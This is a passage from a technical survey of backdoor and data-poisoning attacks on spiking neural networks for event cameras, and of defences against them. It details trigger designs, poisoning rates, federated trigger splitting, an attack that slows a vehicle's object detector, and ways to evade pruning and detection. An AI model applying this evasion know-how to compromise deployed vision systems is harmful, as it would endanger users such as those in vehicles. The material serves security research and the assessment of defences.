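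The poisoning rate here is the share of the training set that the attacker also used with abnormal settings. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well at rates of 1%, 3% and 5% but much less well at 2% and 4%. Miah and colleagues conclude that the attack's success does not vary linearly with the rate and that an attacker must find a suitable rate by testing. Random differences between training runs would be a simpler explanation.

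This attacker needs more control than someone who poisons data, because he must train the model, deliver it with a slightly raised threshold and alter inputs while it is in use. A company that supplies finished models could do the first two. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack, but resetting the threshold to 1.0 would weaken it. Three of the four datasets contain ordinary images, so the only evidence on event data comes from N-MNIST, a set of digits that is an easy test.

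### Overloading an object detector

In *Event Burst Trigger*, false boxes in the training data teach a detector to propose many unnecessary ones, which slows it down. The attacker can alter recordings and their box annotations but has no control over the model or its training. Baek and colleagues tested three triggers:

- The single-polarity patch fills a small square with events that are all rises or all falls.
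- The weighted patch places events according to the activity around each pixel, so that they look more like those of a real object.
- The spread noise scatters events thinly over the whole frame in two consecutive time steps.

According to Baek and colleagues, even thinly scattered events can have a large effect, because a neuron that does not fire in the first step can still reach its threshold in the second. When this happens across the whole frame, many neurons fire together, and the model learns to propose boxes in response.

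Baek and colleagues measured harm with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered frames from GEN1, a set of event recordings of city traffic. They counted the boxes that the detector proposed, and timed both the step that removes duplicate boxes and the complete detection. The table shows their results on a desktop graphics card when 20% of the training frames were poisoned.

| Trigger | Proposed boxes | Time to remove duplicates | Total time | Loss of detection accuracy (scale 0 to 1) |
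|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.17 ms | 42.6 ms | – |
| Single-polarity patch | 5,848 | 2.34 ms | 45.2 ms | 0.047 |
| Weighted patch | 3,250 | 1.06 ms | 43.6 ms | 0.021 |
| Spread noise | 10,495 | 6.66 ms | 49.5 ms | 0.099 |

Spread noise produced 1.8 times as many boxes as the single-polarity patch, and removing duplicate boxes took 2.8 times as long. If the removal time were proportional to the square of the number of boxes, it would have been 3.2 times as long.

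Detection as a whole slowed much less, by about 16% in the worst case, because removing duplicates normally takes less than half a percent of the total time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 10 centimetres in the extra 7 milliseconds.

The slowdown could matter more on a small computer inside a vehicle. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a board built for such uses, the attack made removing duplicates take 3.9 times as long. The lowest processor load rose from 53% to 75%, leaving less capacity for other tasks, although the peak was 100% either way.

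The slowdown required both a burst of spikes and false boxes in the training data that matched a size the detector looks for. With boxes of 8 by 8 pixels, removing duplicates took 2.8 ms, but with boxes of 2 by 2 or 160 by 160 pixels it took only about 0.5 ms. Boxes of 40 by 40 pixels also caused a large slowdown, but detection accuracy fell by 0.37, which a victim would probably notice. Even small false boxes form dense groups where there is no object, so someone who looked at the annotations could discover the attack.

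The recordings show real traffic, but an attacker on the road would need access to the data inside the vehicle or a way to produce the same events in front of the camera.

### Splitting a trigger over time in federated training

In federated training, an attacker who controls a few participants can tamper with their local data and training, but not with the server or the other participants. The server averages the models it receives, so one malicious model among 50 has a small effect. The attacker can compensate by scaling up the model's changes before sending them, or by using several malicious participants.

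Two research groups applied this to event data in 2024. Federated attacks on graphs split a trigger into several subgraphs, whereas these attacks split it over time. With $K$ malicious participants and $T$ time bins, participant $k$ adds the trigger only in the bins $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{(k-1)\,T}{K}<\tau\le\frac{k\,T}{K}.$$

Each participant's poisoned recordings contain only part of the trigger and have the target label. To activate the backdoor in the shared model, the attacker adds the whole trigger in all $T$ bins.

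Abad, Picek and Urbieta (2024), in *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning*, used recordings with 16 bins and a patch covering 30% of the image. They compared two, four and eight attackers, each with a slice of the trigger, with a single attacker who used all of it. Each attacker poisoned 10% of his own data. These are the ASRs when all 50 participants took part in every round:

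| Dataset | One attacker | One attacker, enlarged changes | Two attackers | Four attackers | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 9% | 49% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture | 7% | 16% | 32% | 55% | 84% |

The split attacks did better, but they also used more malicious participants. Eight attackers make up 16% of the participants and poison about eight times as much data as one. A fair test of splitting the trigger would compare it with the same number of attackers each using the complete trigger.

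The small amount of data per participant probably explains much of the result on gestures. Dividing 1,176 training recordings among 50 participants leaves about 24 for each, so each attacker poisons only two or three. The shared models also performed poorly without an attack, classifying about 50% of the gestures correctly, compared with 92% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

In *Spikewhisper*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair test by using three attackers in both the split attack and the comparison. They divided each recording into 18 bins. In the split attack, each attacker added a small square to six bins, using a different polarity from the other two. In the comparison, all three attackers used the full 18-bin trigger.

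On N-MNIST, the split attack with a static square passed 99% ASR after 42 rounds, when the comparison attack was at 2%. On CIFAR10-DVS, it passed 99% after 120 rounds, when the comparison attack was at 50%. With a moving square, it reached 95% on CIFAR10-DVS after 190 rounds, while the comparison attack ended at 48%. The split attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

Participants who all train on the complete trigger do worse, even though their training data matches the trigger used at test time. This may be because Fu and colleagues gave the split-trigger and complete-trigger attacks the same total number of trigger pixels. A complete trigger covers three times as many bins as a slice, so attackers using it must have poisoned fewer recordings or used smaller squares. Either could weaken the attack, so the result does not show that splitting the trigger helps when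 the number of poisoned recordings and the size of the squares stay the same.

A single slice hardly activated the backdoor in the shared model. When the complete trigger's ASR passed 99% on N-MNIST, the three slices alone had ASRs of 0.5%, 2.0% and 1.3%, possibly because the network combines its outputs from all time bins. Each slice may raise the score of the target class too little to change the prediction, while the three together raise it enough. This would also fit the finding that the attack failed when each attacker used only two of their six bins, and worked but needed more rounds when each used four.

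The square's size and position also mattered. On N-MNIST, after 60 rounds, a 3-by-3-pixel square in a corner had an ASR of about 100%, but a single pixel had less than 1%. The 3-by-3 square also failed in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

Fu and colleagues made the attack easier by including all three attackers in every round. Each round had ten of the 50 participants, so random selection would have included all three attackers in only 0.6% of rounds. Abad and colleagues did test random selection, with a tenth of the participants in each round. On N-MNIST, two attackers had an ASR of only 5% with 25 participants, but the ASR was 100% with 50 participants. They attribute failures like the 5% result to chance, because the server may not choose an attacker in the last rounds, and the other participants' training then weakens the backdoor.

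Participants in a real system also have different kinds of data. When Fu and colleagues distributed the digits unevenly, the split attack still worked but needed about 60 rounds instead of 40. Abad and colleagues found larger drops in attack success on harder data. With all 50 participants in every round, four attackers had an ASR of 58% on CIFAR10-DVS when the data was unevenly distributed, compared with 100% when it was evenly distributed.

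Both groups simulated the participants with standard datasets and added the triggers digitally. Splitting the trigger makes the poisoned training data less conspicuous, but it doesn't make the trigger easier to add when the model is in use, because the attacker still has to alter every time bin of a recording.

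## Image defences applied to event-camera data

An image defence can fail on event data because the network is spiking, or because the defence adds up the time bins before it searches for a trigger. Spiking networks that classify ordinary photographs help separate these causes, because a photograph has no event timing. In *BadSNN*, Miah and colleagues tested such networks with several standard image triggers. For one trigger, a faint picture blended into photographs of traffic signs, retraining the network on clean photographs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 6% while clean accuracy stayed at 93%, which shows that spiking neurons alone do not defeat every image defence.

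### ABS, STRIP and Spectral Signatures against patches

In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad and colleagues adapted four image defences to event data. They changed ABS to process all 16 time bins together and ran it on models with static patches. On every dataset, ABS flagged clean models as backdoored and named the wrong target class for backdoored models.

Abad and colleagues attribute ABS's poor results to the lack of ReLU functions, on which it relies. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing ABS on a ReLU network trained on the same recordings. ABS also expects the same trigger in every input, so moving patches and generated noise would cause problems even in an ordinary network.

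To apply STRIP, Abad and colleagues blended recordings bin by bin, which preserves their timing. The entropies of clean and triggered recordings overlapped, and in some tests the clean recordings had lower entropies, whereas STRIP assumes that triggered inputs have lower ones. The average entropy was about 0.01, compared with about 1 for CIFAR-10 photographs. An entropy that low typically means the model assigns about 99.9% probability to one class. A model this confident about every blend gives clean and triggered inputs almost the same score.

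*T-Backdoor* reports the opposite result for static patches. STRIP separated recordings containing these patches from clean ones almost perfectly, detecting nearly all of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Both studies used spiking networks, and their architectures for N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS were the same. Neither spiking neurons nor event data is therefore enough to defeat STRIP. Differences in training may have made the models in *Sneaky Spikes* more confident.

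Abad and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against static and moving patches. After they removed the samples it flagged and retrained, the attack success rate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of the four datasets. The defence had flagged clean recordings and left poisoned ones in the training set.

The removal limit may have made this failure unavoidable. Abad and colleagues removed only the 15% of samples with the highest scores. If an attacker relabels 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes, about half of the samples in the target class are poisoned. Removing 15% of that class then leaves at least two thirds of the poison, even if every removed sample is poisoned. Abad and colleagues do not give the poisoning rate for this test, but their patches worked best at 10%. At that rate, the result is weak evidence of whether the poisoned samples have separable features.

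### Where each defence loses the timing

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño and colleagues tested five image defences against timing triggers that leave the rate frame unchanged. Each defence had to reduce the 16 time bins to a form it could examine, and the stage at which it did so largely determined what it could detect. The tests covered a convolutional network and a transformer on each of three datasets, with three training runs per combination. The defender had clean recordings from the test set and, where a defence needed it, full access to the model, which is more than many real defenders would have.

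They tried two versions of STRIP. One adds recordings bin by bin, as Abad and colleagues did. The other first reduces both recordings to rate frames. If $R(x)$ is the rate frame of the incoming recording and $R(z)$ that of a clean one, every bin of the blend contains

$$\frac{R(x)+R(z)}{T}.$$

A timing trigger does not change $R(x)$, so the network receives the same blend with and without the trigger. This version therefore fails with any threshold or network.

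Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and pruning need one number per neuron. Riaño and colleagues used each neuron's average number of spikes per bin in the last hidden layer. Averaging also discards the time axis, but only after the neurons have responded to the timing. For example, if a neuron doesn't fire when events are spread out but fires once when the same events arrive in a burst, its average over 16 bins rises from 0 to 1/16. A timing trigger can therefore change these averages, so a failure of these defences is an experimental result rather than a consequence of the method.

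The defender using Neural Cleanse searched for one patch and repeated it in every bin. Such a patch cannot alter the timing of events, so the search cannot recover a timing trigger. The search can still flag a backdoored model if poisoning happens to make the target class unusually easy to reach with a small patch.

Each detection rate in the table is the share of poisoned or triggered recordings that a defence finds when it wrongly flags 1% of clean recordings. Random guessing would find 1% of the poisoned or triggered recordings.

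| Defence | Where it discards timing | Result | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP on rate frames | Before the network | Detection rate of 1% in all 18 tests | By construction |
| STRIP on time bins | Timing kept in the blend | At most 2%, except for one result of 8% | Observed only |
| Activation Clustering | After the spiking neurons | Above chance in 3 of 18 tests | Observed only |
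| Spectral Signatures | After the spiking neurons | Up to 100% on two convolutional networks, inconsistent elsewhere | Observed only |
| Neural Cleanse with one patch for all bins | In the search for a trigger | Index of at most 0.47 on convolutional networks; flagged the target class in two of three runs on the N-MNIST transformer | Cannot recover the trigger, by construction |
| Pruning | After the spiking neurons | ASR fell by at most 28 percentage points | Observed only |

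Keeping the timing did not help STRIP because blending hides the trigger. Suppose two recordings contain 1,600 events each, and the attacker compresses one into a single bin out of 16. If the other recording's events are spread evenly, the blend has 1,700 events in one bin and 100 in each of the others. Blending therefore keeps the burst but fills the 15 empty bins. This would explain STRIP's failure if the network had learned to respond to the empty bins as well as the burst, but Riaño and colleagues did not test this. *T-Backdoor* also found that STRIP detected static patches but could not reliably detect the paper's timing triggers.

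Activation Clustering found none of the poison when the attacker compressed recordings into one bin (the concentrate trigger). All three results above chance came from the front-load trigger, which moves events towards the start. Two of them were averages of 33% and 67%, each with a standard error of 33 percentage points, which would fit complete detection in one and two of the three runs, respectively. Riaño and colleagues discount both results because they vary so much, but a defence that works in two runs out of three still has some use.

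The method also had little margin for error on the gesture data. It treats the smaller of two clusters as poisoned, but 48 of the 97 target-class recordings were poisoned, so even a perfect split would have made the poisoned cluster only one recording smaller than the clean one.

Spectral Signatures had the clearest success. On the convolutional networks, it found all the concentrated recordings for both N-MNIST and gestures, all the front-loaded recordings for N-MNIST, and 83% of the front-loaded recordings for gestures. These were clean-label attacks, so the usual argument that poisoned samples keep the features of another class does not apply.

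Riaño and colleagues also checked whether this success came from augmentation (small random changes that add variety to training data), since the clean recordings in the test had been augmented and the poisoned ones had not. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Augmentation alone gave an AUC of about 0.5, the value for random guessing. When they augmented both groups, the AUC was still 1.00 on the two networks, so the method had detected the change in timing.

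On the gesture transformer, the AUC was 0.26, so poisoned recordings usually scored lower than clean ones. The features carried some information about the poison, but a defender who removed the highest-scoring samples would mostly have removed clean recordings. On the N-MNIST transformer, the AUC was 0.83, well above chance but not enough to find the poison at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Riaño and colleagues suggest that the architecture, the model's accuracy or the number of features could explain the differences, but six networks are too few to tell.

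Neural Cleanse worked in some cases where Spectral Signatures failed. On the N-MNIST transformer, its anomaly index for the target class was 4.40 and 3.36 in two of the three runs, well above the threshold of 2. On the gesture transformer, it flagged a class that was not the target in one run. Neither method worked on CIFAR10-DVS.

Riaño and colleagues then adapted the search to find a timing pattern. The defender looks for 16 weights, one per bin, with an average of 1, instead of a patch. Each bin's events are multiplied by its weight, and the search penalises weights that differ from 1. On all six networks, the search recovered a burst in which a few bins had most of the weight. The penalty was between 1.19 and 1.80. If the penalty is the average distance from 1, its maximum is 1.875, when a single bin has all the weight.

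The timing search is not yet a working detector. Riaño and colleagues report one pattern for each backdoored model but no results for clean models, so it is unknown whether those would produce a similar burst. To detect backdoors the way Neural Cleanse does, a defender would also have to compare the search results for all classes.

*T-Backdoor* reports better results for Neural Cleanse on N-MNIST, an easy dataset, where the defence flagged most of the backdoored models. It missed two of the four on CIFAR10-DVS and all four on N-Caltech101. Each group of four included one model with a static patch and three with timing triggers. The success on N-MNIST conflicts with the low index that Riaño and colleagues measured on a convolutional network. One possible reason is that *T-Backdoor* poisons samples from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. This could make it easier for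 a patch, as well as the trigger, to move inputs from those classes into the target class.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning prunes neurons and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. Abad and colleagues tested the two steps separately. They pruned up to 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Pruning alone often reduced clean accuracy sharply and left the attack success rate (ASR) high. Fine-tuning often lowered the ASR and kept clean accuracy high, even without pruning, but it worked less well against moving patches.

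The order of pruning may explain the loss of accuracy. The original method removes the least active neurons first, but Abad and colleagues describe removing the most active ones, which the network is more likely to use for ordinary predictions.

Riaño and colleagues pruned neurons in the original order and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) did not change on three of the six networks. The two largest drops in ASR, 25 and 28 percentage points, had standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so they may reflect differences between runs. Riaño and colleagues argue that clean-label poisoning creates no dormant neurons to prune because the attacker never edits the weights. But an attacker who changes labels need not edit the weights either, and Gu and colleagues found separate trigger neurons after such an attack.

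Riaño and colleagues did not fine-tune the pruned models because they expected fine-tuning only to restore accuracy. The results in *Sneaky Spikes* are a reason to test this. Fine-tuning may even work better on spiking networks than on ReLU networks, where it barely changes dormant neurons. The surrogate gradient in *Temporal Poisoning* is never exactly zero. With the paper's settings, it is about 0.09 for a neuron whose potential stays at 0, so fine-tuning can adjust the neuron's incoming weights if the neuron receives any input.

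An attacker who expects Fine-Pruning can often evade it by poisoning less of the training data. When Abad and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1% or 0.1%, the ASR usually stayed high after the defence, however many neurons they pruned. On the gesture data, 0.1% is about one recording, yet a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 30% of the frame still survived. Fine-Pruning did remove a static-patch backdoor from a model trained on N-MNIST with 1% of the data poisoned. It is unclear why a backdoor learned from fewer samples is usually harder to remove.

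Abad and colleagues also tried training a clean model first, then freezing its last convolutional layer while they trained the other layers on poisoned data. This keeps the backdoor out of the layer that the defender prunes. On gesture data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 79% before Fine-Pruning and 89% afterwards, with a clean accuracy of 90%. On CIFAR10-DVS, the ASR was 100% both before and after. The frozen layer explains why pruning fails, but it doesn't fully explain why the backdoor survived, because fine-tuning can still change the other layers.

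*T-Backdoor* and *BadSNN* also tested several newer methods. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) try to find and remove the neurons most responsible for the backdoor. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the model with a second model as a guide. Two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD) uses neuron activity to guide fine-tuning. The table gives some of the two papers' results on spiking networks, before and after each defence. The rows for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs use photographs and come from *BadSNN*.

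| Trigger | Data and model | Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static patch | N-MNIST, convolutional | Fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 99% → 99% |
| Smart patch | N-MNIST, convolutional | Fine-Pruning | 100% → 11% | 99% → 99% |
| Latency | N-MNIST, convolutional | ANP | 100% → 0.1% | 99% → 99% |
| Latency | CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | Fine-Pruning | 100% → 100% | 68% → 26% |
| Rate | CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | ANP | 100% → 3% | 71% → 29% |
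| Jitter | CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | NAD | 99% → 98% | 71% → 71% |
| Latency | N-Caltech101, ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 100% → 26% | 76% → 66% |
| Rate | N-Caltech101, ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 77% → 76% |
| Jitter | N-Caltech101, ResNet-18 | TSBD | 100% → 14% | 75% → 68% |
| Checkerboard patch | CIFAR-10, ResNet-19 | TSBD | 100% → 9% | 91% → 82% |
| Altered neuron settings | CIFAR-10, ResNet-19 | Fine-tuning | 83% → 85% | 87% → 82% |
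| Altered neuron settings | Traffic signs, VGG-16 | NAD | 85% → 10% | 87% → 70% |
| Altered neuron settings | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CLP | 74% → 7% | 61% → 67% |

Fine-tuning did not weaken the static-patch backdoor on N-MNIST, although Abad and colleagues had found that it often weakened backdoors. This may be because the defender in *T-Backdoor* had only 500 clean recordings for N-MNIST. For each of the other datasets, the defender had 100. On N-Caltech101, that is fewer than one recording per category on average, which may also explain why some defences severely damaged the model.

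In *T-Backdoor*, the ASR stayed above 90% in 47 of 63 tests with timing triggers. In 10 of those 47, however, the defence more than halved the model's clean accuracy, so these cases do not show that a backdoor survived in a usable model. For example, after ANP, CIFAR10-DVS models with the Latency trigger had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of only 10%.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. ANP removed the Latency backdoor from N-MNIST at one pruning threshold but left an ASR of 90% at another. Clean accuracy was 99% at both, so it would not help the defender choose between them.

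Physical triggers were also hard to remove. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño and colleagues applied pruning, fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning to backdoors with flash triggers. These methods weakened some backdoors but often failed against full-frame flashes or reduced clean accuracy so much that the model became unusable.

Miah and colleagues conclude that their attack on neuron settings resists most defences because it mixes the backdoor with ordinary predictions, but their results are less consistent than this suggests. CLP nearly removed the backdoor on CIFAR-100 and raised clean accuracy. NAD worked on traffic signs but lowered clean accuracy by 17 percentage points. Miah and colleagues tested these defences only on photographs, so how well the attack resists them on event data is unknown.

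## Defences built for spiking networks

TMPBD (Temporal Membrane Potential Backdoor Detection) searches a trained spiking network for a backdoor without using recordings. Li and colleagues published it in October 2025 together with a repair method, NDSBM, and describe the pair as the first complete defence designed for spiking networks. Other researchers have looked for triggers in the recordings by counting the events in each time bin.

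### Finding the target class from membrane potentials

A trigger usually changes only a small part of an input but has to outweigh the rest. Li and colleagues argue that a network learns this by becoming overconfident about the target class, sometimes even on inputs without a trigger. When they trained a network on gesture recordings with a static patch and then gave it clean recordings, the average membrane potential was clearly higher for the target class than for the other classes.

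TMPBD measures this overconfidence with artificial inputs. For each class $c$, the defender starts from random event frames and adjusts them step by step until the network favours that class as strongly as possible. Let $\bar U_c(x)$ be the membrane potential in the last spiking layer for input $x$, averaged over the time bins and over the neurons that vote for class $c$. The largest margin over all other classes is

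$$r_c=\max_{x}\Big(\bar U_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar U_k(x)\Big).$$

The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so Li and colleagues ran it from three random starts, for up to 5,000 steps each, and kept the largest result.

The defender then tests whether the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, is an outlier. He fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If $F$ is the fitted probability of a margin no larger than a given value and $K$ is the number of classes, then

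$$p=1-F(r_{\max})^{K}.$$

A value below 0.05 means the model probably has a backdoor and the class with the largest margin is the target. The exponent is needed because the largest of many ordinary margins is high by chance. $F(r_{\max})$ has to exceed 0.995 with 10 classes and 0.9995 with 101 classes.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that works on every clean input. TMPBD does not, so it should also detect triggers that are large or that differ between recordings, as long as they make the network overconfident.

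The defender could compute the same margin from spike counts, which a spiking network uses for its predictions, but counts hide much of the difference. Neurons that reach 10% and 90% of their threshold both have a count of zero. In the gesture example, the average spike counts of the backdoored network looked like those of a clean one, even for the target class. Li and colleagues also tested MMBD, an image defence based on the same margin, with spike counts in place of its usual class scores. On average across three triggers and three datasets, MMBD detected 29% of backdoored models, while TMPBD detected 98%.

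### Detection rates and false alarms

Li and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of trigger and dataset, using gestures, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. TMPBD detected all 30 models with dynamic triggers (generated noise) and always identified the target class correctly. It did equally well on static and moving patches in the first two datasets. On N-Caltech101, it detected nine of the ten models for each kind of patch, but identified the target class correctly for only seven of the models with moving patches.

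It also flagged 4 of 30 clean models, or 13%, although a threshold of 0.05 should produce about 5% false alarms. The paper gives the false-alarm rate for gestures as 10% in one place and 20% in another. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 halved the false alarms on CIFAR10-DVS without missing any backdoors. But to find the best threshold, a defender would need models they already know to be clean or backdoored.

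N-MNIST is a harder case because a few pixels can be enough to identify a digit. These ordinary features act much like triggers, and TMPBD can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues raised TMPBD's accuracy on N-MNIST to as much as 97% by tuning the number of starts and steps, which again requires knowledge that a defender may not have.

The outlier test also assumes a single target class. If a trigger makes the model label each class as the next one, there may be no outlier. On gesture data, the margins still separated clean from backdoored models with an AUC of 0.84, but a defender would have to set a new threshold. The attack was also weak, with an ASR of 64%.

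An attacker who knows about TMPBD could try to hide the network's overconfidence during training. Li and colleagues tested this with a static patch on gesture recordings. When they penalised high potentials for the target class, the attack escaped detection only after its ASR dropped by 96%. When they penalised the target's margin over the other classes, clean accuracy dropped by 27% and the ASR by only 29%, so the backdoor still worked but the model was noticeably worse. Both penalties applied to training recordings. An attacker could instead penalise the margin on artificial inputs like those TMPBD generates. This would take more computation but target the defence more directly.

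Checking one gesture model took 14.5 minutes on a high-end graphics card, compared with just under 19 minutes to train it. Li and colleagues assume the victim lacks the hardware to train a network, so the victim might also struggle to run the check.

### A later test with different networks

*T-Backdoor* reports much weaker results for TMPBD, which detected most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101. The paper concludes that timing triggers resist the defence, but TMPBD also missed patch triggers on N-Caltech101, so timing can't be the whole reason.

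The settings only partly match. For CIFAR10-DVS, both groups used a small network with two convolutional layers, and their results broadly agree. For N-Caltech101, Li and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers, while *T-Backdoor* used a deeper spiking ResNet-18. *T-Backdoor* also divided recordings into 10 frames, whereas Li and colleagues used 16, following *Sneaky Spikes*. *T-Backdoor* did not test dynamic triggers, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the 100% detection rate. The poor result on N-MNIST is expected given Li and colleagues' own warning.

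The comparison is therefore better evidence that TMPBD depends on the network than that it fails against timing triggers. Running TMPBD on static patches in both N-Caltech101 networks, with the same number of frames, would show how much the architecture matters.

### Limiting the input to neurons

A victim who has no other model to use can try to repair a backdoored one with NDSBM (Neural Dendrites Suppression Backdoor Mitigation). The name refers to the weighted connections between neurons. Some image defences limit the activations of ReLU neurons, but a spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to limit. NDSBM instead limits the input $X$ that neurons receive from the first convolutional layer of each block:

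$$X'=\max\big(F,\;\min(C,\,X)\big).$$

The ceiling $C$ removes unusually strong inputs. The floor $F$ is needed because connections can have negative weights.

In the formula, NDSBM limits the combined input from many connections. Li and colleagues describe this as clamping the weights themselves, since a spike has the value 1 and passes on its connection's weight unchanged. That is true of a single spike, but if three spikes arrive through connections with weights of 0.5, the input is 1.5, and a ceiling of 1 reduces it even though every weight is below the ceiling.

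The defender needs clean recordings, but not their labels, to find suitable limits. He starts with limits so wide that they change nothing, then narrows them while trying to keep the potentials in the last spiking layer close to their original values. Narrower limits suppress more of the backdoor but also more of the ordinary signal.

Combining the repair with TMPBD avoids much of this damage. The original model classifies each recording first, and the repaired model is used only if the original predicts the suspected target class. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR on the gesture data, the only dataset on which Li and colleagues compared repair methods. Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that needs labels.

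| Trigger | Original model | NDSBM | NDSBM with TMPBD | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% / 0.3% | 72.5% / 3.7% | 97.1% / 0.3% | 64.6% / 3.0% |
| Static patch | 98.1% / 100% | 72.2% / 30.4% | 96.3% / 19.9% | 56.3% / 4.4% |
| Moving patch | 97.2% / 100% | 83.4% / 29.9% | 95.9% / 38.1% | 70.3% / 5.9% |
| Dynamic noise | 84.7% / 100% | 89.9% / 8.4% | 92.1% / 2.8% | 88.5% / 3.3% |

The paper's abstract gives only its best results, which are for dynamic noise. Patches were harder to suppress. One possible reason is that dynamic noise changes each value by at most 0.01, so the network has to amplify it strongly, and a ceiling removes that amplification. A patch consists of full events and may work through inputs of ordinary size.

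The higher ASR for moving patches in the combined defence is odd, because a triggered recording counts as a success there only if both the original and the repaired model assign it to the target class. Adding the first check to the same repaired model therefore can't raise the ASR. Differences between runs probably explain the increase, since the standard deviation was 35 percentage points.

Li and colleagues used 20 clean recordings per class, which they call a small set. This took up 220 of the 288 test recordings and left only 68 for measuring the results. They did not report how well NDSBM works with fewer clean recordings.

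### The share of events in each bin

Riaño and colleagues built a detector for their own timing triggers that doesn't use a network at all. It can therefore filter a dataset before training. For each recording, the defender computes the share of events in every bin,

$$p[\tau]=\frac{\text{events in bin }\tau}{\text{events in the whole recording}},$$

and derives five features from these shares:

- The entropy is low if a few bins contain most of the events. The detector reverses its sign so that a higher value is more suspicious.
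- The peak is the largest share in any bin.
- The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 if all bins have equal shares and close to 1 if one bin has everything.
- The KL divergence measures how far the shares differ from the average profile of clean recordings.
- The phase feature shifts the clean profile bin by bin, with wraparound, and records how far it has to move to match the recording best.

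The concentrate trigger compresses a recording into one of 16 bins, which raises the peak to 1 and the Gini coefficient to 0.94, from 0.06 and 0 if the events were evenly spread before. Shifting a recording only changes which bin has which share of the events, so the entropy, peak and Gini coefficient stay the same. Riaño and colleagues added the phase feature for this reason.

Each feature's limit is the 99th percentile of its values in 2,000 clean training recordings, so the detector needs no poisoned examples. A recording's score depends on the feature that exceeds its limit by the most. Using all five limits unchanged could flag up to 5% of those clean recordings, but the reported detection rates allow 1% false alarms in total. At that rate, the detector found every recording with the concentrate or front-load trigger and 93–94% of those with the shift trigger.

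The results do not show how the detector would do against an attacker who tries to evade it, as Riaño and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the features to match their triggers. The Jitter trigger from *T-Backdoor*, which swaps frames, would be a harder test. Swapping bins $a$ and $b$ leaves the entropy, peak and Gini coefficient unchanged. If $q$ is the average clean profile, the KL divergence changes by

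$$(p_a-p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_a}{q_b}.$$

This change is zero if the two bins have equal shares, either in the recording or in the clean profile. If the shares are 0.08 and 0.05 in both, the change is $0.03\times\ln1.6$, or about 0.014. By comparison, compressing an evenly spread recording into one bin gives a divergence of $\ln16$, or about 2.8. The phase feature would probably not help either, because the other 14 bins still match the clean profile without any shift.

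An attacker may not need to move whole frames. Yu and colleagues made unpoisoned networks misclassify more than 90% of gesture recordings by moving fewer than 2% of the spikes, which changes any bin's share of the spikes by less than 0.02. But nobody has shown that a backdoor can work with a fixed rule that moves so few spikes.

The detector also depends on bins of equal duration. If the victim cuts recordings into slices with equal numbers of events, every share is $1/T$, so all five features become useless and swapping two slices would not change the counts.

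The Rate and Latency timing triggers in *T-Backdoor* repeat whole frames, so a defender could search for identical consecutive frames. Neither group tested this search, which would not detect the Jitter trigger.

### Spike counts with and without the clean recording

*T-Backdoor* uses event counts to argue that patches are easier to detect than timing triggers. It compares triggered recordings with their clean versions using the KL divergence of the counts per frame, the Wasserstein distance (how much must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other) and the relative change in the total count. On N-MNIST, the KL divergence was 23.45 for a static patch, 6.02 for a smart patch, 1.92 for Latency and 1.26 for Rate. For Jitter, all three measures were exactly zero on every dataset.

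A defender can't compute these measures for an incoming recording without its clean version, which he doesn't have. The measures show how much a trigger changes the counts, but they don't show that someone could detect it.

The values also do not fit the printed formulas. With 10 frames, moving all events from the first frame to the last gives a Wasserstein distance of 9, the largest possible, but the paper reports 247.5 for a static patch on CIFAR10-DVS. A static patch also adds similar numbers of events to every frame, which should barely change each frame's share of the events and so give a KL divergence near zero. The code may instead compare the frame counts as an unordered set of numbers, which would explain the large distances and would always give zero for Jitter. With the printed formula, swapping two frames gives a KL divergence of $(p_a-p_b)\ln(p_a/p_b)$, which is zero only if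 both frames contain the same number of events.

*T-Backdoor* includes a separate anomaly score that a defender could use, because it needs only 100 clean reference recordings. The score adds up how unusual a recording is in its total count, its counts per frame, the differences between consecutive frames and the variance across frames. On CIFAR10-DVS, it separated recordings with all three kinds of patch from clean ones. On N-MNIST, the separation was large for moving and smart patches but moderate for static ones, and on N-Caltech101 the scores overlapped substantially. Recordings with timing triggers scored almost the same as clean ones on all three datasets.

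Activity inside the network may reveal more. On CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, about two thirds of the spikes differed between a clean recording and the same recording with a timing trigger. But this comparison again requires the clean version. It also checks whether the same neurons fire in the same time bin, so a harmless delay would lower the overlap too. *T-Backdoor* leaves building a working detector from these signals to future work.
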